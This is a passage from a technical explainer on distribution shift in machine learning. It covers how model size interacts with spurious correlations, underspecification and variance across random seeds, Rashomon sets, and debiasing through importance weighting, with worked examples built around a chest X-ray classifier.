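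Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose this explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* and make it precise for a linear model. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number of noise features. To memorise an example, the model puts a large weight along that example's noise vector. The noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so memorising one example hardly affects the predictions for the others, and the sum of the squared weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of memorised examples. When a linear model can fit every training example, gradient descent (the usual training method) converges in direction to the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights. If the minority is rare enough and the spurious feature is clean enough, that solution uses the spurious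 feature.

The effect matters most when developers try to protect the minority groups by *reweighting*, which weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Suppose the two animals are equally common, so the 1,000 images fall into groups of 475, 475, 25 and 25 by label and background. After reweighting, each group carries a quarter of the total weight. The background rule gets both small groups wrong, so its weighted error is 50%. The shape rule gets about 10% of each group wrong, so its weighted error is about 10%. A small model therefore does better with shape.

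A large model can drive the loss on every training example towards zero with or without weighting, and a weight of 20 makes little difference to a loss that is already near zero. Sagawa and colleagues show that an overparameterised linear model converges to the same classifier whether or not the examples are weighted.

They tested this on Waterbirds, on synthetic data, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. For CelebA they varied the width of a neural network. For Waterbirds they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and varied the number of random features computed from its output. The figures below are error rates on the worst group.

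| Data | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

In every case, larger models had lower average error. The last column shows that under plain ERM the worst group did badly at every size, so shrinking the model would not have helped. Increasing model size hurt the worst group by cancelling the benefit of reweighting.

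The controls on the synthetic data support the explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the larger models did better on the worst group too. Regularisation strong enough to stop a large model from fitting every example also reduced the harm under reweighting, but it raised average error somewhat. They acknowledge that they assumed the spurious feature was less noisy than the core one in the synthetic data, which may not be true of other data.

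### Why other studies found no harm

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network trained with ERM. Networks trained from random weights did about equally well on the worst group at every size. Pretrained networks improved with size on Waterbirds and MNLI and stayed about the same on two CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one.

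Much of the apparent conflict disappears when results are compared under the same training objective. Sagawa and colleagues also found no harm from size under ERM, so the results for networks trained from scratch agree. The two studies also cover different sizes: Pham and colleagues trained their models until they fitted nearly all the training data, whereas the best reweighted models in the other study were too small to do so. Comparing models that can all memorise the exceptions cannot show what happens when a model first becomes able to memorise them.

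Pretraining probably explains the improvement on Waterbirds, since a deeper pretrained network may supply better features for recognising birds. Sagawa and colleagues instead added random features to the output of a fixed network, which gives the model more capacity to memorise but no new information about the image. A result that is "no worse" can still be bad, as Pham and colleagues list an ERM worst-group accuracy of only 39.5% for Waterbirds.

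*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and its large version has 340 million. The study used HANS and also PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap is misleading in both datasets.

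| Model | MNLI (in-distribution) | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The larger models did better on HANS, but size made little consistent difference on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trace the gains to counterexamples already in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. As the researchers removed more pairs with high overlap of this kind, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. The PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so the 247 counterexamples in that training set may have been too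 few.

Some of the large models' gain on HANS may come from extra training updates rather than size. They trained on batches of 16 examples instead of 32, which gave them twice as many updates per pass through the data. Longer training helped on HANS, where accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass, while accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three.

More recent results are no tidier. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after further training on data in which 10% or 90% of examples contained a spurious pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers, while DPO and KTO use judgements of which answers are better or acceptable. These are the accuracies on one instruction-following task:

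| Method and share of spurious examples | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| DPO, 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO, 90% | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| SFT, 90% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

The largest model came first with DPO and last with SFT, and many of the gaps are small enough to be noise. The smallest model also belongs to a later release than the other two (3.2 instead of 3.1), so the models differ in more than size. All three date from 2024, and extrapolating from them to the much more capable models of 2026 would be risky.

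### Simplicity bias

A large network has the capacity to learn several features, but training may still leave it using only one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In one of them, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label.

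Randomising one feature at a time showed which feature a network used. Randomising the complex features left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the simple one reduced it to about 0.5. Networks of several architectures ignored the complex features entirely.

This differs from the memorisation account, in which the network relies on the spurious feature because that feature has fewer exceptions. Here neither feature has exceptions to memorise, so adding parameters to the network need not change which feature it relies on.

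It is less certain how far this extends to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in a natural image. They define the bias formally and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can worsen performance on one group, even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the model.

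### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical argument that models need to be large to be robust. It concerns smoothness, which mathematicians measure by the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

If L is small, a small change to the input can change the output only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise allows must have, roughly,

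L ≥ √(nd / p)

The proof relies on *isoperimetry*, a property of some high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits n noisy labels with probability only about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. Rearranging gives the bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

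For 10,000 images of 784 pixels each, a model with 10,000 parameters may be able to fit the labels, but its L must be at least about 28. Lowering that bound to 1 takes 7.84 million parameters. A model that has barely enough parameters to fit its data must therefore be sensitive, which goes against the idea that size itself causes brittleness. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that stable classifiers need overparameterisation.

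The bound is a minimum, so a large model can still have a large L. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) sets out the conditions it depends on: noisy labels, bounded parameters that affect the output smoothly, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Real images may not meet the last condition. More importantly for natural shift, a smooth model can still identify cows by the grass, because moving a cow from grass to sand changes the pixels a lot.

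### Rarely active neurons

Ben Braiek and Khomh give a different reason to distrust large networks, based on *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that become active on at least one test input. The measure is borrowed from software testing, where engineers track which lines of code their tests have run. Testers create synthetic inputs to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive, and these inputs can expose errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh infer that only some of the parameters capture the patterns the task needs. The others may have stayed close to their random starting values, so an unusual input that activates them could produce unpredictable results.

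In many networks, an inactive neuron receives no update, so one that is inactive throughout training keeps its initial weights. But neuron coverage is usually measured on test inputs, and a neuron that is inactive on those may have been active on training images. It may also respond correctly to something rare, such as the laser treatment scars in the retinal photographs.

The evidence that these neurons cause failures is weaker still, because Ben Braiek and Khomh argue for the link but report no measurements. Inputs that activate new neurons are often unusual in other ways, and those differences alone could cause the errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers could find the neurons that stay inactive on all the training data, switch them off, and rerun the shifted test. If those neurons cause the failures, accuracy should recover. The argument also seems to imply that larger networks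 do worse under shift, but Tu and colleagues did not find this on HANS.

### A test for a particular model

Since the published results depend so much on the set-up, the X-ray developers would do better to test their own pipeline:

1. Keep the training images, the objective and the starting point the same for every size. The starting point can be random weights, or networks pretrained on the same data.
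2. Train at least four sizes of one architecture, including one too small to fit the training set. Record the training error of each to see where the interpolation threshold lies.
3. Give each size the same tuning budget and the same rule for choosing settings and stopping. A single learning rate for all of them is simpler, but it may suit one size better than another.
4. Repeat each run with several seeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, cite evidence that even the random starting weights can affect which features a model favours.
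5. Compare the sizes on worst-group sensitivity and on sensitivity for each scanner at 90% specificity, as well as on the i.i.d. test.

If the developers plan to use reweighting, they should run the comparison with and without it, because the best model size may differ between the two. All the models are tested on the same images, so counting the patients for whom two model sizes give different predictions will detect a difference more easily than comparing their separate scores.

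If a larger model improves the average but lowers sensitivity for bedridden patients, a smaller or more strongly regularised model is worth trying. If sensitivity for these patients is equally poor at every size, shrinking the model will probably just lower the average, and the developers should re-examine the data instead. In either case, a stopping rule based only on i.i.d. accuracy may end training while the rare groups are still improving, as they were in the experiments on HANS.

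## How to test for an underspecified pipeline

Suppose the X-ray developers train the same network six times, changing only the seed. All six versions score the same on held-out images, but their sensitivity on scanner D ranges from 84% to 91%. Every run uses the same data and network size, so neither can explain the spread. The pipeline doesn't determine how its models behave on scanner D, so their behaviour there depends on the seed.

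### The set of near-optimal predictors

D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Let F be the set of predictors that the pipeline could return. Those with near-optimal risk form a subset:

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here R is the risk on the training distribution, R_min is the lowest risk in F, and ε is a margin too small to matter in the held-out test. The version of the paper that D'Amour and colleagues published in 2022 adds the requirement that the predictors be distinct. This is useful because two networks can have different weights and still give the same answer to every input.

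A large F* does no harm if all its members meet the developers' requirements. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. A pipeline that ends with an i.i.d. test enforces only accuracy on data like the training data. Any other property of the model may depend on the seed, the order of the examples or even the hardware.

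### A case with two weights

The smallest example is a model that predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training distribution y = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁, so the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)·x₁. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. The data then shift so that x₂ = −x₁, while y is still x₁, and the prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)·x₁. For an input with x₁ = 2, the right answer is 2 both before and after the shift:

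| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction before the shift | Prediction after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |

All four models have a held-out loss of zero, and gradient descent does not favor one over another. Since x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout training, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) has a difference of 0.4, so it ends at (0.7, 0.3), and its output after the shift is 40% of the correct value. The random starting weights fully determine what the model does under shift, and more training data of the same kind would not change this.

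D'Amour and colleagues give a more realistic example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how long the infection lasts. The growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. With growth of about 10% a day, β could be 0.3 and D five days, or β could be 0.15 and D 20 days, and both pairs fit the early data equally well. But under the standard model, about 58% of the population eventually catches the disease with the first pair and about 94% with the second.

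### Structural failure and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a *structural* failure, in which the best predictor on the training distribution is wrong for the task. The earlier two-animal example was structural, because an ideal learner would choose the background every time.

If the background had been only as reliable as the shape, the pipeline would have been underspecified instead. The two situations look quite different after retraining:

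| Reliability in training | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy where the background is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Background 95%, shape 90% | 95% in every run | 50% in every run |
| Background 90%, shape 90% | 90% in every run | Anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on the run |

A structural failure shifts the results of all the retrained models in the same direction, whereas underspecification makes their results differ. If the failure is structural (first row), trying more seeds won't help, and the developers have to change the data or the training objective. If the pipeline is underspecified (second row), it can already produce a good model, and the developers only need a way to get one reliably.

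The results are harder to interpret if every run fails in the same way. The cause may be structural, but the shifted images may also be too poor for anyone to classify, or the training procedure may favour one member of F* so strongly that changing the seed never produces the others. A single model with the same held-out score and a much better score under shift would show that the failure was not structural.

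### The seed test

Developers can run the test in five steps:

1. Fix the data, the split, the architecture, the settings and the stopping rule. Choose the stress tests and the largest acceptable spread before seeing any results.
2. Train the model several times, changing only the seed. If the pipeline starts from a pretrained network, repeat the pretraining with different seeds as well, if the budget allows.
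3. Confirm that the held-out scores are equal to within a margin chosen in advance. A run that scores clearly lower has trained badly and doesn't belong to F*, so report it separately.
4. Run every stress test on every model, using the same test examples for all of them.
5. Compare the spread on each stress test with the spread on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues do this by dividing each model's deviation from the average by the standard deviation of the held-out scores.

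The test evaluates the pipeline, not any particular model. If the developers release one of their six models and never retrain it, they can just measure that model on scanner D. They need the spread across models to know whether next year's version, trained the same way, is likely to perform as promised too.

The number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to learn. Suppose it observes a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The table below gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation for different numbers of runs, assuming scores are normally distributed across seeds. The last column gives the chance that none of the runs shows a failure that affects one run in ten.

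| Runs | True standard deviation (points) | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 to 12.6 | 73% |
| 6 | 1.2 to 4.9 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.4 to 3.7 | 35% |
| 30 | 1.6 to 2.7 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 0.5% |

Six runs are therefore enough to notice a large spread, but not to measure it well. About 30 runs seem more sensible if an occasional bad model would be dangerous, though few teams can afford that for a large network.

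### Separating seed effects from sampling error

Scores on a small stress test would vary between runs even if all the models were equally good, because each model makes its mistakes on slightly different examples. Let s² be the variance of the observed scores across runs, n the number of test examples, and d the average share of examples that exactly one model of a pair gets right. Two equally good models then have scores that differ with a variance of about d/n. Half of this comes from each model, so

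seed variance ≈ s² − d/(2n)

Suppose the runs' sensitivity on scanner D has a standard deviation of 2 points, and d is 6%. With 1,050 pneumonia patients, sampling accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which leaves 1.9 for the seed. With 100 patients, sampling accounts for 1.7 points and leaves 1.0 for the seed, and that estimate is very uncertain.

Researchers usually report a score with an interval that covers only sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on fine-tuning a language model, estimated the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark at ±3.4 points and found that training variance was roughly twice as large. Any comparison of two training recipes on that benchmark would therefore be much less certain than the reported interval implied.

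The subtraction becomes unreliable when the seed effect is the smaller part of the variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied image generators, where one seed controls training and another controls which images a finished model produces. It tried to split the variation between training runs into separate sources. For a measure called Inception Recall, the parts added up to 90% more than the total, because noise from sampling the images dominated every estimate. More test examples, or more generated images, would reduce this noise.

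### Results from vision, medicine and language

For their main vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also used 30 seeds to fine-tune BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They then tested all the models on ObjectNet and on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in percentage points.

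| Test set | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's spread across seeds was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. ImageNet-C has 50,000 images for each corruption and severity, so sampling error can account for only about 0.2 points of the 2.4-point spread. D'Amour and Heller add that a model's result on one corruption may be a poor predictor of its result on another, so no seed was generally robust.

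The spread between runs is still small compared with the drop in mean accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and a run two standard deviations above the average would score less than five points higher. Most of the loss is common to all the runs, and the seed explains only some of the rest. ResNet-50's spread on ObjectNet was also barely larger than on ImageNet. Robustness to synthetic shifts only weakly predicts robustness to natural ones, so the pixelation result does not show that seeds matter much for real photographs.

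The medical experiments are closer to real use. One research pipeline produced models that detect diabetic retinopathy, as the Thai screening system does. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed and tested the models on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. AUC varied more between models on the new camera than developers would have expected from the standard test. A second pipeline classified skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy for particular skin types varied. Trained laypeople assigned the skin-type labels from old photographs, so some labels may be wrong. Each skin type also has fewer test images than the whole set, so the correction for sampling error is especially important here.

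For language, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five different random seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 seeds per task, producing 100 models per task. They then measured how much the models relied on associations between gender and occupation, for example when deciding which person a pronoun refers to. This reliance varied with the seed, and models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another. A developer who downloads one pretrained network and varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss the variation between pretraining runs.

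The health-record study examined models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. These models can use physiological signals, such as blood results, or operational ones, such as when staff ordered a test. Operational signals may be useless in a hospital with different routines. D'Amour and colleagues altered the time stamps in the test records and found that models with similar standard performance reacted differently. They report similar instability in genetic risk scores, where small changes to the pipeline affected how well the scores transferred between populations.

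### A speech recogniser trained with six seeds

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much larger seed effect on natural data than the one measured on ObjectNet. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned a speech recogniser with two billion parameters on 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, repeating the training with six seeds. They measured the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The six models were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out LibriSpeech, but as much as 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers.

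The model with the best held-out score was the worst on Common Voice, so keeping the best run, as is usual, would have meant choosing the wrong one. A version with eight billion parameters showed a similar but smaller contrast, with scores across three seeds varying by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

Common Voice is harder, and scores on harder data tend to vary more. To allow for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average word error rate. This ratio was 1.1% on the easy part of LibriSpeech, 4.7% on its hard part and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty probably explains only some of the increase. They also checked for sampling error by expanding a set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The confidence interval for the accent gap became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation across seeds fell only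 from 1.27 to 1.22.

These models all started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training examples and the random dropout of neurons. Without dropout, at least 78% of the standard deviation remained on each of the four measures. This suggests that the order of the examples matters most, although small random differences in the computer's arithmetic may have contributed.

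The seed also affected how much error rates differed between groups of speakers. In a second test collection, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points across the six models. A conventional confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues then compared the seed with a deliberate design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8%. But compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gaps by age and gender.

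### Claims that one model beats another

If retraining the same model changes its score, a small lead over another model may be due to chance. When comparing single runs of two systems, Ginjala and colleagues suggest trusting a difference only if it exceeds 2.77 times the standard deviation across seeds. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both systems' scores vary. On their main measure of the ethnic gap, the difference must exceed 0.30. They warn that figures based on six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

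Medical imaging papers often claim a lead of a point or two. An earlier analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of papers on classification and 53% of those on segmentation had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong winner, without even considering seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the seed variance of each model, δ_A² and δ_B², to that analysis. For segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, the standard error of the difference becomes

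SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B) / n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores across patients, r is the correlation between those scores, and n is the number of test patients. The seed terms are not divided by n, so a larger test set cannot reduce them. Sanchez and colleagues use s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01. With these values, the lead needed to keep the chance of a false claim below 5% works out as follows, in points on the Dice score (a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 100 here):

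| Test patients | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.3 |

A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence on a test set of any size, if the seed effect really is one point.

That condition is the weakest part of the argument. The study is a simulation, and its estimates of the seed effect come from earlier experiments with 16 to 188 test patients. The reported standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points, and some of that variation may be sampling noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect the seed effect to be smaller on large test sets, though perhaps not within particular groups of patients.

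The correction also depends on whether the comparison is between two trained models or two training methods. A hospital choosing between two finished products can find out which is better by testing both on enough of its own patients. The seed terms belong in the calculation when a researcher claims that one method beats another, because others will train the method again with different seeds.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

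Statisticians knew of this ambiguity long before deep learning, and D'Amour and colleagues connect underspecification to two older ideas. One is the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models in a class whose loss is within a small margin of the best, so it is nearly the same as F*. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers who study Rashomon sets often ask what the good models have in common, such as whether they all depend on a particular feature. Work on underspecification also considers the pipeline, which may return some members of the set often and others never, and focuses more on how the members behave in use.

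*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person. If two pneumonia models each misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 patients, they may be wrong about entirely different patients, so 100 people's diagnoses would depend on which model the hospital installed. This can happen without any distribution shift.

A pipeline can also be underspecified without any predictive multiplicity on familiar data. In the two-weight example, every member of F* gives the same prediction for every training and test input, and the members disagree only after the shift. Comparing individual predictions on held-out data takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot replace a stress test.

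### Why agreement between seeds is not proof

The two-weight example also shows how the seed test can fail. If every run starts with both weights at zero, their difference stays at zero and every run ends at (0.5, 0.5). Fifty seeds would then produce 50 identical models, all predicting zero after the shift, even though F* still contains every pair of weights that sums to 1. Tiny random starting weights give almost the same result.

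Changing only the seed can produce predictors from just the part of F* that the rest of the pipeline allows. Changing the learning rate, architecture or pretraining run may produce predictors from other parts. A large spread in stress-test results across seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a small spread shows only that the choice among these seeds made little difference on these tests with these settings.

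Code generation offers a parallel, though "underspecification" there refers to a prompt with several possible readings. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three language models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, asked for ten programs per task, and ran them on the same inputs. On vague versions of MBPP, a set of beginners' problems in Python, all ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the tasks. Several existing tools would classify those tasks as clear, because they assume that a model will answer an unclear prompt with programs that behave differently from one another.

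The shared reading was often wrong. One unaltered MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a program that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. The models settled on a single wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of tasks on the vague versions of MBPP, compared with 10% to 16% with the original descriptions. Vagueness made almost no difference on a set of harder competition problems. The models often agreed on a wrong program there even when the description was complete, so difficulty seems a more likely cause than vagueness.

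The study sampled repeatedly from finished models and did not retrain them, so it is not evidence about seeds. But the logic carries over. Richter and Papadakis use a formula for how many agreeing samples are needed to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the chance of a different result is at most ε:

k = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

For 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, k must be about 300. By the same formula, six agreeing training runs show only that the chance is below 39%, at the same confidence. In both settings, the bound applies only to results that the same sampling procedure could produce, so it would not have exposed the problem with the zero starting weights.

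### Responses and their costs

The most direct response is to add data that distinguish between the members of F*. In the two-weight example, one training example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and y = 1 forces w₁ − w₂ to equal 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only perfect solution. A million more examples with x₂ = x₁ would not rule out any of the solutions. In practice, the difficulty is knowing which examples are informative and paying someone to collect and label them.

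The speech study fits this account, though not perfectly. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data to 960 hours and included more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. But going from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech increased the standard deviation across seeds by 37%. Training for three passes through the data instead of one also increased it. Variety therefore probably matters more than volume, but a separate experiment that changed the variety and kept the volume fixed was too small to confirm this.

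A second option is to build a requirement into the model. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested this on a simulated task of pushing an object into position. It compared a network that could treat a rotated scene only as a rotated version of the original with an unconstrained one. Over five seeds, moving to unfamiliar orientations changed the constrained model's error by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees, and the unconstrained model's by between +4.5 and +15.2 degrees. The constraint lowered the average change in error and made the result depend less on the seed.

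Such a constraint helps only if it is true of the task. Requiring the same answer for a chest X-ray and its mirror image would be wrong for a model that has to detect a heart on the wrong side. A constraint can also remove the spread without fixing the problem. Penalising large weights in the two-weight example selects (0.5, 0.5) every time, but those weights are useless after the shift. Developers can impose many requirements more loosely through augmentation, without redesigning the network.

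Developers can also train several models and keep the one that does best on the stress test. This needs no change to the pipeline, but it requires several training runs and two sets of labelled shifted data. The second set is necessary because the chosen model's score on the first is partly luck. The possible gain depends on how much the models' stress-test scores vary. The best of 50 ResNet-50 models should score about 25% on pixelated images, compared with 20% for the average model and 76% on clean images. In the speech study, choosing a model by its score on Common Voice instead of LibriSpeech would have made a difference of 8.57 points.

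An *ensemble* avoids the choice by averaging the predictions of several models. In the experiments that Sanchez and colleagues collected, ensembles reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 2.4 to 0.5 points for one lymph node classification task, and from 2.2 to 1.2 for detecting pancreatic cancer. However, an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing per patient, and averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. In the two-weight example, averaging models with random starting weights gives predictions close to zero after the shift, even if a few of the models predict correctly.

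For the X-ray classifier, labelled images from scanner D would probably be the best use of the money, since the developers need them for testing anyway and could collect more for training. An ensemble is more attractive if the runs disagree about individual patients but have similar sensitivity overall. If all the runs lose the same 4 points on scanner D, neither an ensemble nor a carefully chosen seed is likely to recover much of the loss.

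## How to debias the training data

Debiasing changes which training examples a model learns from, or how much each one counts. If developers know how the target population differs from the training data, they can weight the examples to match it. If they know only which group each example belongs to, they can balance the groups. If they know neither, they must guess which examples are under-represented, usually from the behaviour of a model they have already trained.

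### Collecting the missing examples

Collecting new examples is the only remedy here that adds real information about a neglected group, so developers should find out what it would cost before trying anything else. The X-ray developers have no alternative for scanner D, because they have no training images from it and can't make up for that by reweighting images from the reference scanner. New labels are also necessary under concept shift, because the old ones follow a rule that no longer applies.

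*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* points out that most group-based methods assume each group's training examples reflect its true distribution, an assumption that often fails for small groups. If a data set has eight photographs of waterbirds on land and all eight show ducks, giving them more weight teaches the model about ducks rather than waterbirds in general.

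The new examples have to cover every label. If the developers collected only pneumonia patients from scanner D, the scanner would be associated with pneumonia in the data, and they would have recreated the flaw in the covid-19 data sets. It would be safer to ask a hospital for all its X-rays from a given month, including those of healthy patients. The developers should also record attributes such as the type of machine, because several of the methods below need them.

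### Weighting towards a known population

Suppose the developers can't collect more data but know what the target population looks like. The risk they care about is the expected loss on that population:

R_target(f) = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) · p(y|x) · p_target(x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

R_target(f) = E_train[ w(x) · L(f(x), y) ], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

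This method, called *importance weighting*, relies on two conditions. The first is that p(y|x) is the same in both populations, so the shift must be a covariate shift. The second is *overlap*, which means that p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is. Otherwise, computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

If portable machines took 10% of the training X-rays but take 40% of those at the target hospital, each portable image gets a weight of 4 (0.4 / 0.1) and every other image gets a weight of 0.67 (0.6 / 0.9). This weighting is valid if portable images look much the same in both places.

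Nobody knows the two densities for whole images, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. The developers train it to tell target images from training images, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a training image an 80% chance of coming from the target population, that image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The target images don't need labels. However, Zech's team could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of X-rays, and a classifier that accurate would give nearly every training image a weight close to zero, as if the two populations didn't overlap. Weighting by a few relevant attributes, such as age and severity, is more practical.

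For groups, the weight is p_target(g) / p_train(g), on the condition that the distribution inside each group stays the same. Giving the four groups in Waterbirds equal total weight produces these figures:

| Group | Training images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 |

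One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and so does one labelling mistake among the 56. The *effective sample size* measures the cost of such uneven weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would estimate the average loss as precisely:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 16 / (1/3,498 + 1/1,057 + 1/184 + 1/56) ≈ 652

The 4,795 images therefore have an effective sample size of about 652. By the same formula, adding 100 images of waterbirds on land would raise it to about 1,220, while adding 100 images of landbirds on land would leave it at about 652.

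Developers who can't collect more examples from the rare group can cap the weights. A cap of 10 raises the effective sample size to about 1,140, but the rare group carries 13% of the total weight instead of 25%. The training loss becomes less noisy, but it no longer quite matches the loss on the target population.

### Balancing groups by resampling

Many developers have group labels but don't know the target mix. They often give every group equal influence, which is a guess about the target mix rather than an estimate of it.

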